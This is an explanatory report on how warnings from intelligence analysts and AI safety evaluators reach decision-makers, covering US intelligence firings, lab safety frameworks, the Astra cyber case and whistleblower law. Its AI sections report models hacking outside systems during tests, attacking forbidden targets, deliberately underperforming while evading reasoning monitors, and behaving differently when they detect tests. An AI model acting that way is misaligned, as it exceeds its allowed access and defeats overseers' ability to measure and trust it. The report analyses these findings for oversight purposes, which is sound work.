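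The order of events and the official reason are established. We can only infer that Gabbard fired them over this assessment, but the inference is strong, given the timing and her office's complaint about their handling of intelligence. To support that complaint, her office would have to identify a judgement that went beyond the evidence. Having served under the previous president is not evidence of bias. Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the council quoted in *Estimating the estimators*, wrote that he had no idea of his staff's politics, apart from the few people closest to him.

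Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, that August and gave no official reason. In June, the agency had made a preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while President Trump was saying that they had obliterated it. The administration called the leaked assessment "flat-out wrong", and Gabbard and the CIA's director cited new intelligence that the setback was years, according to The Independent's *Hegseth fires Pentagon leader whose agency determined Iran strikes were less effective*. Unnamed officials told Reuters that Kruse was fired because of the assessment, according to Telegraf.news (2025).

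That explanation is plausible but less certain than the one for the Venezuela dismissals. Hegseth removed two other commanders at the same time, and Hindustan Times' *Hegseth fires top Pentagon planner as Trump mulls renewed Iran strikes* reports that at least 26 generals and admirals have left or lost their posts since he took office. With so many departures, a few would follow an unwelcome assessment by chance. The same caution applies to General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, whom Hegseth fired in April 2026 without giving a reason. In Los Angeles Times' *Inside the Pentagon, fears of a disrupted war effort* (2026), a congressman recalled George warning that the war with Iran was using up weapons faster than the United States could replace them.

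Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned in March 2026 because, he wrote, Iran had posed "no imminent threat". Cohen (2026) reported in *'Iran posed no imminent threat to our nation'* that defence officials had told Congress that Iran was not planning to attack unless struck first. But in his resignation letter Kent also accused Israeli officials and the media of deceiving the president, so readers could argue about that accusation instead of his judgement of the threat.

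A leader can also stop consulting officials who disagree. Drozdiak, Sullivan and colleagues reported in *US excluded spy chief Tulsi Gabbard from Maduro plan* that the White House left Gabbard out of months of planning on Venezuela because she had opposed military action there. Vice President JD Vance called this false.

Bill Pulte, who replaced Gabbard as acting director, made deeper cuts in June 2026. He fired six of her political appointees and removed 45 career officials from their roles, according to Lillis, Cohen and Holmes in *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*. Will Ruger, one of those he forced out, had overseen the president's daily intelligence briefing and had opposed military action against Iran before he joined the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that about 20 of the National Intelligence Council's staff, including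 senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, had been removed or had chosen to leave since the changes began under Gabbard. The council had already lost another chairman by May, according to Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026).

Accounts differ on why Pulte made the cuts. Jewish Insider's *Acting DNI Pulte forces out top Gabbard deputy Will Ruger* (2026) cites a report that they were aimed at the "deep state", but SpyTalk's *From the front lines at Liberty Crossing* describes managers assuring the dismissed staff that nobody suspected them of being part of it. Trump had also told Pulte to shrink the agency, which could explain many of the cuts even if there was no dispute over analysis.

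Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and the loss of security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. This is the fog that Glaudemans describes, and it is just as hard to measure. Collins and Langan-Riekhof lost their jobs even though the judgement on Venezuela survived, so their successors have a reason to be careful. Most of what the successors write is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed.

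### What an analyst can do

An analyst under pressure should keep dated drafts, in the agency's own files if they are classified. In 1991 the CIA could not find the two papers on the Soviet Union and the Third World that Goodman accused Gates of suppressing, so senators could not judge their quality. Written records can also help an honest manager. Gates's 1982 memo about one of the papers survived, and it made a substantive objection, that the draft gave no sense of how the Soviet approach had changed.

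It also helps to ask for the reason in writing, in a way that the manager can answer easily:

> You asked me to take out the paragraph on other explanations. Is the evidence too weak, is the source too sensitive, or do readers not need it? I would like to note the reason in the file so that we can address it in the next draft.

A manager who has a good reason can give it in one line, but one who just dislikes the conclusion has to invent a reason or drop the request. Analysts should also get the original request for a paper in writing. In 1985 Carolyn Ekedahl doubted that her superiors would accept any analysis of Soviet activity in the Third World, so she asked her deputy division chief to check that MacEachin wanted one. The deputy told her that he did. When new managers killed her draft, they said MacEachin had never heard of it.

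Attaching a dissent works only if the analyst's agency allows it. Limberg threatened to add dissenting footnotes to a 1984 estimate so that he could bargain over the text. By his account, Gates told him not to add any, and he lost most of his leverage when the other side learned of this. Gates denied having a policy against such footnotes. Limberg's office again could not dissent from a 1985 estimate about Iran, Libya and Syria, but the State Department's intelligence bureau made a similar objection in a footnote. An analyst whose own agency will not object can therefore take the evidence to another agency that might.

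A dissent has to go out with the paper it disputes. John Hibbits, a branch chief in the Soviet office, spent a couple of days and nights writing a critique of the 1985 paper on the Pope, but the CIA had already distributed the paper. He heard nothing more about his critique until 1991.

The last step short of resigning is to decline to sign the assessment. The DIA's 1981 memo is a good model because it was courteous, conceded the faults in the agency's own draft and gave a reason for refusing. A single analyst has less leverage than an agency because a manager can find another author, but that author then has to defend the judgement. Analysts should refuse only the wording that the evidence does not support, and offer wording they would sign.

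Horton's resignation got the attention of Congress and the newspapers but ended his influence over the estimates. He did put a fuller account of his differences with Casey on the official record. None of these steps protects an analyst from dismissal, and anyone thinking of going to Congress or the press should first find out which disclosures the law protects.

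## How warnings about dangerous AI capabilities reach the people who decide

The people who test an AI model for dangerous capabilities usually work for the company that wants to sell it. They send their warnings through a procedure that the company wrote and can change, to executives who also have customers and competitors to think about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published such a procedure, which sets capability thresholds, or levels of ability at which the company says it will apply stronger safeguards. People who disagree about what a model can do therefore also disagree about what the company has to do next.

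### OpenAI's route from test to decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks whether its models could help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. Each category has a High threshold, for models that would make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create an unprecedented danger. Models need safeguards before release if they reach the High threshold, and during development if they reach the Critical one.

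Evaluators first run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The evaluators send the results, with any caveats about interpreting them, in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, SAG also receives a Safeguards Report and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision.

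OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leaders can also decide without SAG, so the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Someone has to make the final decision, and a panel that could delay a release forever would in effect be running the company. But a warning can get lost at several points on this route. If the automated scores are low, SAG may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If SAG's members disagree, the chair can decide, and the framework does not require the chair to tell the chief executive who objected or why. The board can reverse a bad decision only if it knows enough to question it.

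OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although the company can limit what it shares about highly sensitive matters. An evaluator with a contested finding should ask, because the summary will show whether the finding was kept.

It is better still to put the doubt in the Capabilities Report, next to the score. Suppose the invented test team had agreed that 8 successful break-ins in 20 runs would suggest a dangerous capability, and the model managed 6. The team could write:

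> The model broke in on 6 of 20 runs, below the 8 we had agreed would suggest a dangerous capability. We do not think this rules the capability out, because we stopped every run after an hour and the model was still making progress in four of the failures. We can repeat all 20 runs by Thursday, giving each a day instead of an hour.

Without this note, SAG would see only that the model had scored below the threshold. The team is also applying OpenAI's rule of treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

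### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

A bigger change followed in the summer. OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early results suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it needed a broader approach than the Preparedness Framework, with safeguards throughout training. Axios reported the same day in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way.

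By November, OpenAI required a model to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by its employees to public release, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An evaluator can therefore object before many people have made plans that depend on the model.

The same post states that determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, whereas the 2025 framework had SAG review every covered deployment. The new wording may refer only to extra reviews during training, in which case SAG now reviews more than before. But if it also applies to releases, someone else now chooses which disputes SAG sees. An evaluator at OpenAI would need to find out which is true before relying on SAG to hear a warning.

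### Anthropic's route

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models. Internal feedback on a Risk Report goes first to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. It then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. External reviewers must state where they disagree with the report.

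OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but the Preparedness Framework does not require the experts to list their disagreements. Such a requirement would be useful even when an expert accepts the overall conclusion, because the board would learn which parts of the argument the expert doubts.

A company that picks its own reviewers can pick sympathetic ones. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review and to approve or reject the reviewers the company proposes, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It also promised the Trust regular briefings.

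The February rewrite also weakened the response a warning can trigger. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

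A duty to pause helps a dissenting evaluator more than a leader's freedom to pause, because the evaluator then has to establish only that the model has the dangerous capability and that the safeguards are inadequate. If pausing is optional, the evaluator must also persuade the leader that a pause is justified despite its drawbacks, which means working out how high the risk must be to justify one.

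### Breaches and mistaken judgements

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it protects employees from retaliation. A February 2026 update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Someone who thinks the company followed its rules but reached the wrong conclusion has to raise that through feedback on the Risk Report instead.

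Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy illustrates the difference. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days late, which anyone could confirm from the dates. Some evaluations had also omitted basic ways of getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk that this had substantially understated the models' abilities to be low. An evaluator who thought the risk was high could have filed a noncompliance report, but an investigator could have confirmed only that the techniques were missing and would have needed specialists to judge whether they mattered.

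OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy may cover a little more. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the policy to report possible violations or raise concerns about how the company implements the framework, and a badly designed test could count as poor implementation. But the only reports OpenAI promises to investigate are those of potential noncompliance. An employee who wants to report a possible violation and also dispute a judgement should file the two separately, as Peck could have done at the NRC, and send the disputed judgement to SAG.

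### Google DeepMind's tracked levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels. Under the February 2025 version, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council were to approve the response to an early warning. An evaluator there would first have had to find out which body would decide.

*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google added tracked levels below some of the critical ones. This could help a dissenter ask colleagues to recognise that a model has reached a tracked level without claiming that it has reached the critical one. But a leader could also assign an inconvenient warning to the tracked level instead of treating it as critical. To prevent this, the evaluator can propose at the outset which result would move the model up to the critical level.

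Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the company's newest frontier model against both kinds of level and covers outside testing and deliberate underperformance. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that the report runs to 217 pages and that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds. He also complains that he often could not tell what a score meant, and that Google compared Argon with whichever older model made it look better. Google's own decision-makers may have had the missing context, but an outside expert would find it hard to challenge the assessment using scores like these.

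### When nobody can rule a capability out

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standards, a set of stronger protections against the theft and misuse of a model, to Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. That threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed it.

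A "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced. A specialist who wants safeguards only has to show that the evidence of safety is inadequate, and the people who want to go without them have to supply better evidence. The standard makes most sense when even a low probability of danger is enough to justify the safeguards.

It does not remove the disagreement, however, because people can differ over what counts as ruling something out. Take the invented test from earlier, with its 80% sensitivity and 10% false positive rate. Each negative result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22:

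| | Team | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 30% | 5% |
| After one negative result | 9% | 1.2% |
| After two | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| After three | 0.5% | 0.06% |

If "ruled out" means a probability below 1%, the leader will be satisfied after two negative results and the team after three. If the test detects only 40% of dangerous models, the team will need ten. These figures assume that the tests fail independently. If every test misses the capability for the same reason, such as testers giving the model too little time, repeating the test will add almost nothing. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on what probability means "ruled out" and which different kinds of test would count towards it.

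The standard is also only as strict as the safeguards it triggers. In the same month as the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been sensible, since employees with legitimate access are very hard to guard against. But a dissenter who has won the argument about capability should check whether the promised safeguards have changed.

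As models improve, companies can rule out fewer dangerous capabilities, and a company that strengthens its safeguards whenever it is in doubt will end up applying the strongest ones to everything. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to describe the most relevant risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. People who disagreed about the threshold could still agree to publish the report, much as the invented leader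 could approve a limited release without accepting the team's estimate.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from evaluations only a few days old that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

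| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced the finding and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Promised to revise its framework and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
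| 3 September | Released Astra |

A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. By September, experts had seen Astra take over a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer, and combine several operating system flaws to gain full control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites these results along with automated tests. On this evidence, the doubt of early August was justified. OpenAI had tightened its controls without waiting for certainty, which would have delayed them by three weeks.

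It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework exactly. For a Critical cyber capability, the 2025 text requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused a lot of work on Astra but continued the training and evaluations that met its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI could answer that Astra did not count as Critical just because the company could not rule that out, or that the new controls were the safeguards it had to specify. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and on 18 August it was still planning the update. An employee who thought the company should have halted all work could have raised this as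 possible noncompliance without disputing Astra's abilities.

These steps don't show whether anyone at OpenAI disagreed. A company may pause because all its specialists want it to, or release a model despite objections that outsiders never hear about.

After OpenAI called Astra Critical, the question was whether its safeguards were good enough. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

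Both results are large improvements, and OpenAI had other layers of protection, including monitors that could stop a task and tighter limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. But a dissenter could reasonably ask what the remaining 8.5% of requests produced, and whether an attacker could keep trying. Even if a model makes no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%.

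### Tests that understate or overstate a capability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes another reason for caution. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, it could do so while evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. It could also sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that Astra was following instructions in these tests and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did. The results are evidence that Astra can hide its behavior, but not that it tends to. They still make every low score less reliable, because evaluators can no longer assume that the monitors would have noticed a model deliberately underperforming.

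If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI's framework lets evaluators either find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored. Assuming an upper bound is another way to shift the burden of proof, and people may argue about how high to set it.

Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. thezvi writes that Gemini 4 Argon detects tests much more than earlier Google models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. An evaluator who suspects this effect should say which results it would change and in which direction. A model that behaves well because it detects a test will look safer than it is, but if it successfully breaks into a system during the test, its awareness is no reason to doubt that result.

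Other flaws in tests make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training. The leader in the invented example had the same suspicion about the test team's model. To check, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

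The new version also helped with saturation. Once a model gets a perfect score, a benchmark cannot show whether it barely solves every task or could do much harder ones. But twenty tasks is a small number, so if a model solves half of them, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The experts' attacks on a real browser and operating system were better evidence about the Critical threshold, because the threshold describes attacks on real systems.

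OpenAI also ran these cyber tests with the access it gives trusted defenders, who face fewer restrictions than ordinary users. This is the right way to measure what the model can do, and an attacker who got around the safeguards would have the same access. Quoting these scores as the danger from the public version overstates the threat. A warning should give figures for both levels of access, or at least say which level its figures are for.

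### What reviewers have disputed in public

Published reviews mostly question a company's argument rather than its conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, questioned the method of an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. Such criticism matters even when the reviewer accepts the conclusion, because Anthropic will presumably use a similar argument for its next, more capable model, and a flaw that makes no difference today could make one then.

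Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks its case into numbered claims, which makes it easier for a reviewer to reject one without rejecting the rest. For example, Anthropic argues that it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals their developers did not intend) that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

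Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If two checks each miss a hidden problem 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If both rely on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere, that figure could rise to as much as 20%. Anthropic lists one limitation as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, so a reviewer could usefully ask how many of the four arguments would fail if they do. Anthropic also includes a review of the assessment written by its own model, Claude. Claude may find errors, but it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer when the question is whether models like Claude can be trusted.

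Criticism has occasionally led to a documented change. After the February rewrite, readers pointed out that Anthropic's threshold for AI research was ambiguous. It could have meant that AI had doubled the overall rate of AI progress, or only that it had doubled researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity may not double progress, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Two people could therefore have agreed on every fact about a model and still disagreed about whether it had crossed the threshold. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the overall rate.

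In another dispute, by Calvin's account, Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later withdrew from that position, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better. The two explanations were compatible, since a faulty test may give a model the opportunity to attack someone without explaining why the model took it.

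### Deadlines and competitors

Anthropic's early policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests that would fail to bring out a model's abilities, but this meant a new ability could go unmeasured for longer. When a launch date sets the deadline, evaluators can seldom move it, and the quality of the testing suffers.

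Safeguards can require more computing, and delays can reduce a company's lead. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Between February and June of that year, Anthropic had kept its most capable models from general release while it strengthened their cyber safeguards, and Amodei believes this probably gave up much of its lead. He said this while defending his company's record, but a leader who believes it will want strong reasons for the next delay.

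A company's own rules can also let competition affect the assessment. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework divided safety experts when it came out.

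The argument behind the clause is sound but limited. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding it prevents less harm, so r in the action threshold is smaller. But the last condition only stops OpenAI's safeguards from falling below its rival's. If the rival has hardly any, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet the condition. Protection therefore depends on the judgement about overall risk, which is the kind of judgement that specialists and leaders dispute. An evaluator who hears that "everyone will have this soon" should ask whether the other model is really as capable, whether the same people can get it, and how many months the company's own safeguards would give defenders.

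OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers be required to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies do not lose business to careless ones, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. A common rule would remove a company leader's best commercial reason for rejecting a warning. Someone would still have to judge whether a developer's evidence was adequate, preferably someone who did not work for that developer.

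## Escalating after a warning has been rejected

A dissenter's next step should depend on whether the decision-maker understood the warning and answered it. "I know you say 30%, but I think the model had seen the solution in training" is an answer. "We promised it to the customer by Friday" may be a good reason to release the model, but it does not address the danger. Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because the decision-maker may never have received the warning. In 1986, nobody told NASA's shuttle programme manager about Thiokol's objection.

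### The steps and what they cost

The cheapest way to find out is to write back to the leader the same day and include her reason:

> You have decided to release the model on the 20th without a second test. As I understand it, you think the model had seen the solution in training, so we would learn nothing new from a second test. That test uses unpublished weaknesses. Does that change your view? If I have your reason wrong, I'd like you to correct me so that I can give it accurately if anyone asks.

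The leader may correct the reason, mention a fact the team did not have, or realise that she turned down something the team never asked for. If she confirms the reason, whoever reads the warning next will see both sides.

| Step | When it makes sense | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Written restatement | Nearly always | An hour, and a record that could leak |
| Next superior | The leader did not answer the main point | Some of her trust |
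| Formal channel | A reply can arrive before the harm | Time, and more people reading secret material |
| Board or inspector general | The harm is severe and executives have refused, or somebody may have broken a rule | Good relations with management |
| Regulator or legislature | The law protects the report, and insiders have refused or would retaliate | Control over who reads it, and perhaps a career |
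| Press | The evidence is strong, the harm is severe and hard to reverse, and the authorities cannot or will not act in time | Secrecy, often the job, and in many places legal protection |
| Resignation | Staying would mean helping to cause the harm | Income, access and most influence |

The later steps are harder to undo, so it is better to try the earlier ones first if there is time. A dissenter can withdraw a memo, for example, but cannot take a document back from a reporter. But a team with two days left may have to skip the formal channel, and a team whose superior hid a test result should skip the superior.

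Going over a leader's head damages trust most when it surprises her, so the dissenter should tell her first and send her a copy of the warning. The dissenter should also tell the next reader who has already rejected the warning and why. Otherwise a dissenter can keep approaching people until someone accepts a mistaken warning, just as a leader can keep asking analysts until one agrees with her.

The choice of audience matters too. The leak of Casey's memo in 1984 made it more embarrassing for the estimators to change their minds, whereas Perroots's letter in 1989 reached a board that could read the files.

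### When to accept the refusal

A leader who has understood the warning, given a reason for rejecting it and followed the organisation's rules is usually entitled to make the final decision. She may know about other dangers that need the same money. If every specialist who loses an argument escalates it, the most stubborn people will make the decisions, and superiors will stop reading escalated warnings.

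Escalation that succeeds can also do harm if the leader was right. When a delay costs 10, the hypothetical test team expects a net gain of 14 from it, while the leader expects a net loss of 6. If escalating has a one-in-ten chance of forcing the delay, its expected value is a gain of 1.4 by the team's estimate and a loss of 0.6 by hers. That may justify an awkward meeting with her superior, but hardly leaking the company's secrets to the press.

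The case for persisting is much stronger when the possible loss is far larger and irreversible. A company can still release a delayed model next month, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot get the copies back. This makes the leader's refusal of a cheap test harder to defend, because after the release the result can no longer prevent the harm. Even on her own 5% estimate, the test was worth 1.9. She may still be right, since her estimate of the loss may already allow for its being irreversible.

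A team that loses the argument about a delay should escalate the leader's refusal to run a test, because a superior can approve a test without deciding who is right about the model. The superior may reasonably suspect that the team will always want one more test, so the team should say which result would make it stop asking.

### What California protects

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained, or plan to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring somebody (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

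A company may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. They can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

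- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The invented team's warning might fall outside this definition because it concerns criminals using the model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act does not cover cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. The team would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had broken its own published safety framework. SB 53 makes that a violation for large developers (those with revenue above $500 million), and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to the government or a superior. The law therefore protects reports of noncompliance more broadly than disagreements about how dangerous a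 model is.

It is unclear whom SB 53 covers. LawAI thinks the wording probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is less hopeful and reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Contractors often do safety testing, but neither SB 53 nor the general law protects them unless a court decides they are really employees.

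Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who reported every month and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. That schedule is too slow for a release two weeks away, and anonymity is little help when the leader already knows who objected. LawAI also found that covered employees can use the process if they act in good faith, but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone could therefore report properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished them.

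If a dismissed employee sues, they have to show that their protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. This helps employees, because companies seldom write down that they fired somebody for complaining. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though a successful employee can also win damages and legal fees.

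Even a fully protected report may not stop a release. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

### Europe and the US Congress

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for potential whistleblowers that the directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, if EU law governs the working relationship. Any of these people can report to the company, a national authority or both. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Authorities have three months to give feedback, or six in complex cases.

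Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. Normally it does so only if they first reported through a channel and got no adequate response. They can skip this step if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or if they have good grounds to expect retaliation or collusion from the authority. These are sensible conditions for going to the press anywhere. But member states have written them into national law differently, and it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally.

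The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people send documents directly to the EU's AI Office and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. An engineer in San Francisco who works for a company the office supervises could use it, but AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the EU's whistleblower directive protects only people whose contracts are under EU law.

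The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no other law. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

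Congress could also weaken California's protection. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models with federal ones. One of the bill's authors is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would stop states from requiring safety plans or incident reports. If states could not impose these duties, employees would have fewer violations to report.

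### Reporting a danger without publishing it

These laws protect people who tell certain recipients about a danger, but they don't give anyone a general right to publish the technical details. If the invented team posted the routes its model took into the network, it would give criminals part of the help it was worried about. It would probably also lose its protection, because SB 53's list of recipients does not include reporters or the public. The EU directive allows people to disclose trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest.

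An authority mainly needs to know how serious the result is and where a specialist can check it. The team could write:

> The model broke into a test network in 6 of 20 runs without a tester's help. In two of those runs it took a route we could not find in any published solution. The company's safety framework requires a further test before release, which the company has not run. We have left out the routes themselves. A government specialist can ask the company for the full logs.

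Koivula and Koch suggest using a personal device to photograph evidence that needs to be preserved. This is risky for people who work with dangerous capabilities, because the device would then hold hazardous material and the company would have a legitimate reason to dismiss them. Koivula and Koch's advice to see a lawyer before disclosing anything is better. AIWI also runs a service that lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

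### What happened to staff who spoke out

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

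SB 53 addressed part of this complaint 15 months later, but the act cites a state working group, not the letter. OpenAI's retreat over the equity is the clearest case here of pressure changing a company's decision, but that decision concerned what former staff could say rather than a model.

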